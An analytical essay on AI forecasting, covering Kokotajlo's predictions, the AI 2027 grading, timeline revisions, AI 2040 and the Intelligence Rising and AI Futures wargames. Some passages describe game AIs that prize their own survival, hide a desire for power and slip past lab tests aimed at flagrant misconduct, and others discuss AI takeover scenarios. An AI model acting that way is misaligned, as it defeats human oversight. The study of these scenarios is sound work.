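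These marks are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who was not neutral. One prediction was that hype would fade in 2024 as growth in chatbot users slowed. The grader listed it among the worst misses, but another reader thought it was exactly right. The grader also had an AI model without web access mark the first two years, and its scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a 0-to-2 scale.

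The forecast also has no good point of comparison. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. The challenge is fair, but few people wrote stories that detailed, so nobody can say how well a typical informed author would have done. The grader compared the forecast only with Isaac Asimov's predictions, which scored lower but looked 36 years ahead on average.

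Kokotajlo told Collier in their 2026 interview that he thought reality had been closer to the story than he had expected. The table compares some of the main predictions with what happened.

| Prediction | Story's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers get better answers by running models for longer | 2025 | Right, and slightly late: the first reasoning models came out in September 2024 |
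| The United States restricts chip exports in a contest with China | 2024 | Right, but two years late |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| AI systems learn to act as agents by playing games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Agents arrived, but developers trained them on mathematics, programming and web research |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | Right |
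| Propaganda and censorship by AI split the internet into ideological territories | 2026 | Wrong |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda, although he remains unsure how large its effect has been. He had assumed that technology companies would keep steering political debate through moderation and that AI would make them better at it, but many companies stopped or changed sides. He was wrong about games because he misjudged the economics. Processing video is expensive, and few customers would pay much for a chatbot that plays Minecraft. A rough calculation in 2021 would have shown him this.

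Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical forecasts were mostly accurate, while the political and cultural ones mostly were not. The outside grader had a similar impression. Technical forecasters can extend a trend or ask what engineers will try next, but neither method works well for predicting changes in political fashion. An official who used the story for planning in 2021 would have prepared early for AI agents and chip controls, but would also have spent money on a propaganda crisis that did not happen as described.

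Kokotajlo's story did better than trend lines at anticipating a sudden change in capabilities. Reasoning models caused the clearest measured break in AI capability, and superforecasters surveyed in 2022 largely missed its consequences. Kokotajlo had described the mechanism a year before that survey. He asked what the obvious next step would be once models could write fluent text, and concluded that they would write notes to themselves. He did not foresee how much this would speed up progress. The outside grader found his predictions too cautious about capabilities, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he had expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, when the number was already in the billions.

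Kokotajlo's record may not carry over to *AI 2027*. He points out that it covers fewer years than his earlier story but more technological change. The earlier story covered three transitions, from predicting text to generating it, then to reasoning in writing, then to acting as agents. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of AI agents, systems that keep learning while in use, new designs and a take-off.

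### *AI 2027* after its first year

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and judges most qualitative predictions to be on pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
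| Annual rate of revenue at the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was at that level in October |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Two different curves | 1.04 times the pace of one and 0.66 times the pace of the other |

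The last row has two results because the graph that the team originally shared contained an error. AI progress was slightly ahead of schedule compared with a central curve from the team's 2025 model, which is consistent with the story's dates, but a third slower than the published curve. The team reported both results. The first comparison helps the team judge its model, and the second is fairer to readers who planned around the graph.

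The headline figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging all of them individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred to average within each category first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less informative than capability. That reasoning is sound, and the choice doesn't look self-serving, since it lowered the team's score. Still, the averaging method can move a summary figure by ten or twenty points without any new evidence.

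Authors who mark their own forecasts know what they meant, so they may accept an event that outsiders would not have recognised as a match. The team credits itself with foreseeing that developers would keep updating models rather than finish training them, but one reader had taken the passage to mean daily or weekly retraining and would have given it a lower mark. The story's claims about how developers train chatbots were mostly true when it came out, as the team acknowledges, so they are weak evidence of foresight.

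Outsiders have checked the story too. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything due by August 2025 had happened by the end of September. A year after the story's publication, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found an "unnerving number of parallels" with events. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, had contributed to the original timelines and thought them too fast. In the story, training an AI to write code also makes it a good hacker, and Anthropic reported the same side effect in Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

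Some of FutureSearch's parallels are looser. In May 2027 of the story, the leading company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the US defence secretary's February 2026 decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge blocked. Both involve politics and safety, but the people, actions and dates differ. A reader who accepts matches this loose will find them for almost any story about AI and government. FutureSearch concedes that it cannot measure how many details were right, and it notes that China, which is central to the story, had barely featured in events.

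### Stretching the calendar

A story whose dates slip can remain usable if events still follow roughly the same course. The AI Futures Project's procedure is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether reality is on the same path, estimate how fast it is moving along that path, and adjust the remaining dates. The estimate is a pace multiplier:

Pace = months into the story that match today ÷ months that have really passed

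New date of an event = start + months into the story ÷ pace

The outside check in September 2025 found events about a month behind the scenario. They had taken five months to cover about four months of the story, a pace of about 0.8. The story's take-off begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At that pace it would begin after 26 months, in June 2027, five months later than written.

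At the later estimate of 0.65, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Using the median of the individual predictions, 0.84, instead would move the start about seven months earlier, to around May 2027. That difference could matter a great deal to a government that needs a year to set up a new office. The team also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which pushed its estimate back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

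The calculation assumes that everything in the story slows down together, but elections, budgets and construction schedules follow the calendar however fast AI advances. Suppose a story has a frightening AI demonstration in October 2026, just before the American midterm elections, and a new Congress that responds to it. At a pace of 0.65, the demonstration moves to the summer of 2027, but the elections stay in November 2026. Voters would choose that Congress before seeing the demonstration, so the chapters about Congress's response would need rewriting.

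Events can also run at different speeds. In the story, the leading company keeps a dangerous model to itself in January 2027. A 0.65 pace would move that to the end of the year. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, about twenty months before the adjusted date. The match isn't exact, because Anthropic announced the model and gave about forty organisations access, while the fictional company hides its model from nearly everyone. But an official who had stretched every date by the same factor would have expected much longer to prepare.

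Forecasters can also use a multiplier to excuse failed predictions. In the story, China brings its AI laboratories and computing power together by mid-2026. Nardo counts this as a miss because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. At a pace of 0.65, the prediction is not due until early 2027, so a defender could call it late instead of wrong. To prevent this, authors could state at publication which events depend on AI capability and which on the calendar, and set a final date after which a missing event counts as an error.

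The speed-up that AI gives to AI software research is the indicator that matters most for a take-off, and it has moved furthest. The team's grading found a much smaller speed-up than the story had predicted, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate for the start of 2025. One critic noted that this measure was at only 17% of its predicted level, and objected that benchmark scores and data centres had pulled up the average. By November 2026, nineteen months after publication, the same team thought that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the story, or about 1.26 times the predicted pace. The two estimates used different evidence, but no single multiplier could have covered both.

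### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

Kokotajlo and his colleagues revised their dates several times after publishing the story. They also changed which milestone they were forecasting, so the table gives the milestone for each date. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone, reached when the company would rather rely entirely on AI than on the world's best human researchers working without it.

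| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Take-off | 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The forecasts first moved later because of both slower progress and a new forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The Irish Examiner reported the change under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. A policymaker who saw only that headline might have concluded that the danger had receded,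 although the forecast had moved by less than its uncertainty.

Within about three months, the forecasts moved back to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement that no measurement required. With a steady four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 × 4).

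In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates only slightly earlier. It also described a basic weakness in its method: nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. It therefore added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about what results from attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2^0.8). Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the probability of such a speed-up by November 2026 had been below 4%. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65%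 chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates in several ways. Extending recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the simulation runs in which AI had sped up progress by the right amount in November 2026. The median of those runs produced a superhuman researcher in February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match an estimate for May 2026 gave later dates.

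Filtering resembles the pace multiplier, but it compares reality with thousands of possible paths instead of one. It works well when many paths remain after filtering. Here, very few did, so the answer rested on a small part of a model that the team believed was wrong, though it could not yet say why. If METR's estimate is right, lowering the assumed speed-up from AI, which did the most to lengthen the forecasts in late 2025, was a change in the wrong direction.

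Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes how much AI had contributed, arguing that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. Doubling the growth of that computing power could by itself raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.24. It would also be strange if AI made each researcher seven times faster, because Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3.

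Tadepalli also argues that the report does not address the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability in everything else. AI systems may need data from other fields that they can't gather quickly, and Google DeepMind's return to the front of the public race suggests that a company can keep up without the most advanced internal research tools. Others moved the opposite way. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, long associated with the view that progress would be continuous, now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

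For a policymaker, the range of the revisions is more informative than the latest date. One well-informed team moved its central estimate later by a year or more and then earlier by at least as much, within twenty months. A plan that works only if the current estimate is right will soon be out of date. The updates are still valuable because the team published its reasons, so readers can see what evidence would change the date again.

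### *Situational Awareness* after two years

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay about the approach of artificial general intelligence. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) says the essay's central claim is that AI will be able to do complex knowledge work at least as well as people by 2027, and objects that the argument rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

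More than two years after Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast, its deadline has not arrived, so it can't yet be judged right or wrong. The evidence so far is mixed. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own office tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The same month, Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that AI able to automate white-collar work would exist before 2028, which is almost the same claim with the same deadline. Aschenbrenner's date is therefore much easier to defend than it was in 2024, though part of that support comes from people who already shared many of his assumptions.

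Readers also learn little from a headline date before it arrives. *AI 2027* includes numerical forecasts in its two chapters on 2025, so its authors noticed within a year that software benchmark scores were behind the forecast and revenue was ahead of it. An essay can provide the same information if it forecasts intermediate results, but readers who want to use *Situational Awareness* for planning would need to extract and date those results themselves.

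### Testing a policy by writing the world in which it works

Narrative forecasts can test a plan as well as predict events. In scenario scrutiny, an analyst tries to write a plausible, concrete story in which a policy proposal makes the world better. At every step, the analyst asks what happens next and whether any actor could do better by behaving differently. If nobody can write such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw. Unlike scenario planning, scenario scrutiny focuses on one plan and looks for where it would fail.

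The AI Futures Project gives the example of a country that wants to beat China to artificial general intelligence. A story about this has to continue past the victory. The winner might have a year before China catches up, and the author must decide whether it attempts sabotage, seeks a treaty, or does little in that time. Many advocates of winning the race have never had to make that choice. Similarly, someone who proposes retraining workers displaced by AI has to describe what happens when AI can also do the new jobs.

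The most useful discovery in the group's own work was that efforts to develop verification had to start well before a pause. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that outperformed the best programmers. It then realised that neither side could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist, so it added a crash programme on verification several chapters earlier in the scenario. The group could have missed this gap if it had written an abstract treaty proposal instead.

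Passing the test is a minimum requirement. The AI Futures Project compares it to asking construction firms for a blueprint, which exposes impossible buildings but does not show which firm should get the contract. The test also suits comprehensive plans better than small ones. A rule on AI liability may help without changing how the story ends, so the group suggests finding a future in which the rule does matter, then asking how contrived the story had to be to get there. Since a story follows only one path, readers can't tell which details its author was sure of and which were arbitrary.

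### *AI 2040* and its critics

The largest attempt at scenario scrutiny so far is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. It recommends a set of policies and predicts their effects. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to the July launch post, also titled *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

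The plan's central mechanism is "total research transparency", which means that everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that researcher can run (Cotra, 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). Governments can then spot dangerous work and negotiate a ban on it. Companies also lose much of their reason to race, because they can't keep a discovery to themselves. Cotra, who supports the idea, calls the plan the most comprehensive account of how things could go very well even if the default is a fast take-off.

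The main criticism is that the plan takes for granted its hardest part, the political transformation it depends on. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a stress test cannot do this. Friedman notes that individual authors gave the plan only a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gave the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these estimates imply about a 2–8% chance that governments adopt the plan and it then lasts a decade without collapse or serious impairment.

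The recommendation could still be good despite the low figure, since people recommend things to make them more likely, and a deal that failed after five years would still have gained five years. Friedman's objection is stronger under the method's own rules, because authors using scenario scrutiny are supposed to ask whether every actor is following its incentives. In *AI 2040*, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, other countries follow theirs, but the United States makes only good choices. The story is therefore a much better test of whether the plan would survive foreign opposition than of whether an American government would adopt it and stick to it.

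Supporters have answered in several ways. Astral Codex Ten treats the plan as a minimum standard, so anyone with a rival proposal should be able to show a future at least as good. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, argues that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even more unlikely, and that the plan would survive economic effects much smaller than predicted. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, says that no other proposal has had comparable public treatment, and invites competitors to write their own. These are good reasons to value the exercise, but they don't make governments more likely to adopt the plan.

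Some disputes are about what the text says. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team denies that it sees only three possible outcomes of advanced AI: lost jobs, permanent domination by one country, or extinction. It says the plan aims for a fourth, in which many countries share the benefits. It also denies that the plan would force every company to use the same approach to alignment.

A more technical objection is that publishing all research could spread methods for building dangerous AI on modest hardware. In the scenario, governments regulate large computing clusters and steer companies towards progress that comes from more computing power, which is easier to control than ideas. This works only if the most important discoveries need large clusters to be useful. Critics who expect a much more efficient method to emerge think secrecy or a ban on some research would be safer.

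Other readers asked why governments with so much political will would not simply dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. Someone on the team's side conceded that this might be as good or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would gain little advantage in a world full of legal computing clusters, but could gain a decisive one in a world without them. The scenario was useful here because it let both sides argue about a specific kind of cheating with a specific number of chips.

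The plan's timetable was out of date within four months. It has the two governments reach their deal in 2029, but in November 2026 several of the same authors forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. Verification is still needed, but there may no longer be years in which to build it. If the plan had stated how long before a superhuman researcher the verification programme must start, instead of giving calendar years, readers could have seen at once that the programme was already late.

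## Open-ended games about competition to build advanced AI

Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose every move in *AI 2040*, including those of the governments they hoped to persuade. In an open-ended game, players with competing goals make the moves, and a facilitator works out the consequences. Two such games are about the race to build advanced AI. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed Intelligence Rising, and the AI Futures Project runs an exercise based on *AI 2027*. The designers call both games tabletop exercises, but in practice they are wargames because the players' choices change the next event.

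### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began as free role play. Players chose their own roles and actions, and the facilitator decided what happened. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a more structured version with four teams: the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. According to *Intelligence Rising*, an introduction from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game started, each turn represents two years and a game often covers ten to fourteen years. Each turn has five steps.

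1. The teams negotiate with one another, in the open or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. A government might offer a treaty and subsidise chip factories.
3. Each team divides its AI research effort among projects, which can include safety research.
4. A team can keep its policy actions or its research secret from everyone except the facilitator.
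5. Once every team has committed itself, the facilitator resolves all the moves together and describes the world two years later.

The facilitator resolves a policy action by considering the team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. They may also roll dice, and they use judgement where the rules don't cover a situation. The limit of two actions forces players to prioritise. For example, an American president who uses both to try to win an election can't take any action on AI.

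Research depends more on luck. In the first structured rules, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI "talent" it had put into a project. Suppose a project succeeds if any die shows a six. A team with three units would then succeed 42% of the time, and a team with six units 67%. Even the team with six units would fail twice in a row about one time in nine, losing four years.

Each success opens later parts of a technology tree, a diagram of which technologies must come before others. The early tree had so many options that some players chose at random. In 2020, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues began testing an online version, which reduced the tree to two lanes of rising levels (*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, 2025). One lane covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other AI that learns by trial and reward in increasingly complex environments.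 The fourth and highest level leads to transformative AI.

### Where a sudden change enters the game

| How the change enters | What decides when it happens | Who decides how big it is |
|---|---|---|
| A team reaches the next level of the tree | Research effort and luck | The designers, who wrote the levels |
| A team reveals research it had kept secret | The team | The designers, since the team can reveal only what the tree contains |
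| A team steals a rival's AI system | The thief's choice, cyber power and dice | The facilitator, within the gap between the two teams |
| An outsider makes a discovery | The facilitator | The facilitator |
| A state takes over a company, or two teams merge | The players | The facilitator |
| A transformative system proves unsafe | A dice roll at the end | The facilitator, who judges how safe the system is and narrates the result |

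Players can speed up or hide a sudden jump in capability, but they can't make it larger than the technology tree allows. If the real technology did something the designers had not imagined, only the facilitator could add it to the game.

The two-year turns also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows 11-fold to 64-fold in two years. Players see all of that growth at once and have no chance to respond partway through. A take-off that lasted a year could begin and end between two moves.

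Adjudication is the main weakness of Intelligence Rising as research because so much depends on the facilitator. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that the common methods break down on novel problems for which there is little experience or data. A main reason is that designers treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are dominant players. The facilitator in Intelligence Rising rules on whether Congress would block a takeover of Alphabet and how safe a new kind of AI would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed on these points. An easy check would be to give two facilitators the same written moves, have them rule separately, and see whether the same team still wins.

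### What three facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked back on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, run from September 2020 to July 2024. Their evidence is what three facilitators remembered. All three had helped design the game and were among the paper's four authors. The fourth author, who had not facilitated, prepared notes to refresh their memories and led the discussion. Each facilitator listed answers to three questions, and together they sorted the answers into groups.

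They had record forms for only 17 of the games, or 40%, and had also written client reports for about a quarter. They exchanged lessons throughout the four years, so their three sets of memories are not independent. They acknowledge all this, and also that designers who run their own game push its stories in particular directions.

They recall mostly gloomy patterns. Companies raced each other, and governments reacted late. Teams formed national blocs and spied on each other, and theft of AI systems or research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI on the last turn. When one bloc fell behind, it sometimes attacked the leader. Good endings almost always needed coordination between rivals, and were most likely when players recognised the problem early and built trust over years.

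The facilitators' opinions changed too. They became much more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept China winning the race, provided that Western states kept their autonomy. This shows that the game can persuade people who know it well, but they were learning from a world they had built themselves. They left the game's effect on other players to separate surveys.

### Findings about the world or products of the rules

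Two groups can get opposite results from games about the same subject. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how RAND's mathematics and social science divisions built political-military games in the 1950s to understand nuclear weapons. The mathematicians were quick to launch the weapons, while the social scientists held back. A reader who saw only one group's results could have mistaken them for a finding about nuclear war.

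*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses "game artifact" to mean a defect in the simulation that corrupts cause and effect, such as an umpire looking up a weapon's effects in the wrong table. The term also covers careless or capricious decisions by players. The artifacts in Intelligence Rising are subtler because they involve no mistake, but one can look for them by asking which rule or group of players would have to change for a pattern to disappear.

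Slow government response is the easiest pattern to trace to the rules. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments act early, and governments get only two policy actions every two years. The rules do not explain how players used those few actions. Some government teams were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were close to building transformative AI. That might be a real human tendency, but the groups that booked the game were mostly universities, training courses, think tanks and companies, so the games provide little evidence of how experienced ministers would act.

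The choice of roles also strongly encourages national blocs, because each government has a large company from its own country in the game. Players on the two Chinese teams often sat together and planned jointly without being told to, while American companies deceived their government more often. But when the American government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require it to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or the courts. The conclusion that China coordinates more easily may well be right, but it therefore partly reflects what the facilitators already believed.

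Espionage is common in these games partly because every team has a cyber score, can act in secret, and can use theft to catch up, so its frequency is little evidence of how often it would happen in reality. The games are a better guide to its consequences, because however often theft happens, a research lead is much less useful if a rival can copy it. Some players spent a whole game building an advantage and lost it near the end because they had neglected security.

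Having several winners at once is dangerous in the game because each team with transformative AI rolls separately for safety, and a single unsafe system is enough to prevent a good result. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good result would be 80% with one developer, 64% with two and 51% with three. If the developers had shared their safety research, their systems would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance would stay closer to 80%. The dice treat safety failures as independent, so it would be useful for a government to ask how far the laboratories' failures would share a cause. A simultaneous finish has some support from outside the game, since the leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals when Kokotajlo's team graded its predictions for 2025.

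In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or build AI jointly, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply or defect, and usually at least one defected. This isn't strong evidence of bad faith, because a defection becomes more likely as the number of teams grows. If four teams each independently comply 70% of the time, at least one will defect in 76% of games, so the result is consistent with teams that mostly keep their word. Asking the question may also prompt players to consider cheating.

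No team delayed releasing transformative AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered the choice in almost all games. This is striking because many players already worried about AI risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and all five conference games took place among effective altruists, a community that pays close attention to AI risk. But the game's ending may have influenced their decisions. A team that waited gave up its chance to win and had no later turn in which to benefit from its caution, whereas a real company would keep operating and could benefit later. Facilitators could test whether this mattered by continuing for two more turns after the first release and telling players so in advance.

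A dice roll every two turns decides the American election, and the facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements. One of them, Ross Gruetzemacher, told Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. But this pattern shows how the players imagine a Republican president, which is a weak guide to what one would do. Almost half the games took place in Britain, and even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

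#### How the rules aged

The designers set AI progress faster than their own median estimates, partly to surprise players and partly so that world politics would still look familiar when transformative AI arrived. To their chagrin, the faster pace turned out to be more accurate. This was an accident, and no amount of play could have confirmed that the pace was right.

The two lanes, language models and training by trial and reward, stayed relevant. The reasoning models that appeared two months after the last of the 43 games combined them. But the levels were abstract enough to fit many possible technologies, so the fact that they still applied shows only moderate foresight. The choice of companies became outdated sooner. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that they had concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft while small startups were producing the best AI, and that they had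 not modelled the rise of companies promoting open models. By 2025, players could represent OpenAI or DeepSeek.

#### Teaching and research pull apart

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) defines a healthy wargame as one that meets its objectives, and treats each part of a game, from the scenario and rules to the players and controllers, as a possible source of failure. By that definition, Intelligence Rising could be healthy for one purpose and unhealthy for another. CSER lists three aims for the game: making transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, teaching lessons from research on AI governance, and studying how people think about these problems.

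The first aim undermines the third. If the designers speed up progress to make transformative AI feel plausible, players' later belief in it results from the design. Robert Levine, a RAND researcher, made a similar objection to crisis games in 1964. According to *Perception and misperception in gaming* (2010), part of a blog on policy games, Levine feared that players would treat a plausible scenario as a probable one because they had experienced it and not the alternatives. He also expected readers to treat any result that looked like a policy conclusion as confirmed. Avin and colleagues sensibly tell players about the fast timeline in every debrief, but a warning in the last ten minutes may not undo the impression left by several hours of play.

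### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project starts its game after the main jump in capabilities. Its *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, which the group has run more than 30 times. The game opens in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, China has stolen a copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides. The group starts there because it considers this the last point in its story that is anywhere near a robust prediction. After that, governments start to consider extreme moves.

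In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler recounts playing the AI in a crisis simulation. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, so players could act several times during a take-off that Intelligence Rising might skip in one turn. AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, so players decided how to respond to a sudden jump in abilities but not how large it was.

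Adler rolled dice to learn what his character valued. The resulting AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. In another session, the player acting as the AI drew its goals from a range that included good, bad and mixed ones. Using chance this way is a good way to represent an unknown, because even the designers can't be sure which AI they will face. But somebody still has to set the odds. If four faces of a six-sided die gave the AI bad goals, two-thirds of games would have a misaligned AI, whatever the true risk.

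Most runs end with superintelligence, as one would expect from a game that starts with AI speeding up its own development. AI Futures Project also reports cyberattacks in every game, invasions of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few. The group does not give a count for each result, so readers can't tell how many games included an invasion or a world war.

#### When one government becomes more cautious

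One participant played two variants that differed in which government feared AI most. In the first, the American president was unusually worried and competent and led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the cautious and competent government, the other players behaved as they expected their characters to, and the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed this to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power, so when it proposed a pause, China gained from almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. A cautious China had little to offer an American government that was willing to take the risk. China couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

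These two games produced one result each, and other explanations fit just as well. The AI's goals were drawn at random. One of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly, and the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. In Intelligence Rising, where play can cover a decade, cautious Chinese teams often did much better. Running the second variant again with a start two years earlier could separate the effect of bargaining power from that of lack of time.

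The second game also produced an idea that does not depend on who won. Missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power, which suddenly made Taiwan's chip factories more important. Suppose the factories add 3% to the world's computing power each month. If two-thirds of the existing stock disappears, the same output adds 9%, and a planner can check that arithmetic without trusting the game. The participant noted that a new AI design that needed a different kind of chip could have a similar effect without a war.

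### What opponents add

Thomas Schelling, an economist who defended crisis games in the same RAND debate, gave the classic argument for them. *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) reproduces it from a 1987 essay. Schelling wrote that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". A scenario writer working alone has this limit, but in a game, opponents think of some of the things the writer missed, because they have different goals and are looking for moves the writer has overlooked.

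This works only if the opponents are separate. In the 1964 exchange quoted in *Perception and misperception in gaming*, Schelling required at least two groups that could not see each other's plans, because only then could they misread a threat or fail to notice a concession. He compared the problem to a picture with a hidden face. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find because they already know where it is. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario has the same problem, since readers learn at once that the AI has hidden goals. In the second variant of the AI Futures game, the laboratories missed the AI's desire for power because they tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which that AI would have avoided.

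The same blog describes a policy game in which Jon Alterman played on the American team. His team thought its allies were following its lead, and congratulated itself. In the debrief, the allies said they had acted on their own interests throughout and that American moves had made cooperation harder. Someone writing the story alone would have had to invent both the allies' motives and the Americans' mistake about them. Games are also good at exposing agreements that fail, because a player who has signed a treaty can look for a way around it while the others assume it holds.

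#### What players cannot supply

Humans play all the opponents, including the AIs, and this limitation matters most after the sudden change in capabilities that these games explore. Adler, who played a superintelligence, points out that his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be. A game can therefore usefully show that a policy fails against a clever person acting as an AI, but a policy that succeeds has passed only an easy version of the test.

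Designers can widen the range of moves a little. Avin and colleagues suggest that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. With four teams, two actions each and six turns, a game would include about five such actions, though all of them would still be things that somebody in the room could imagine.

Officials also can't use these games to estimate how often something would happen. Suppose they wanted to know whether stronger verification would cut the share of broken agreements from 80% to 60%. By the usual statistical conventions, they would need about 80 games with each set of rules. The total of 160 is nearly four times as many as the three facilitators ran in four years, and only a few of those games produced an agreement. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game without success,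 while online players tended to get distracted by their email. Language models could play thousands of games, but the results would then describe how language models behave. Even 160 games with human players would only measure how often agreements fail under the rules of that game.

Rubel calls the knowledge that wargames produce "indicative", meaning that it points to possibilities and causal links that someone must then check by other means. He makes an exception for what players learn about their own organisations. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency discovered that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. This was true whether or not the disaster in the game was realistic. In a game about AI, the officials who would have to act in a crisis can make such discoveries, but students playing ministers can't.

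## Crisis tabletop exercises and red teams

Senior officials could learn most from rehearsing their own jobs, but few can spend a whole day on a game. A crisis tabletop exercise takes a few hours and has almost no rules to learn. RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of these exercises on advanced AI, using a format it first developed for nuclear crises.

### The Day After method

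Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *“The Day After...” Study*, used the method to examine the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Players faced a future nuclear crisis, then returned to the present to discuss what the United States should do beforehand. RAND repeated the exercise with many groups in Washington, partly to find out which schools of thought would dominate a real debate. The crisis was a way to get people thinking about long-term policy, such as the future role of nuclear weapons in American strategy.

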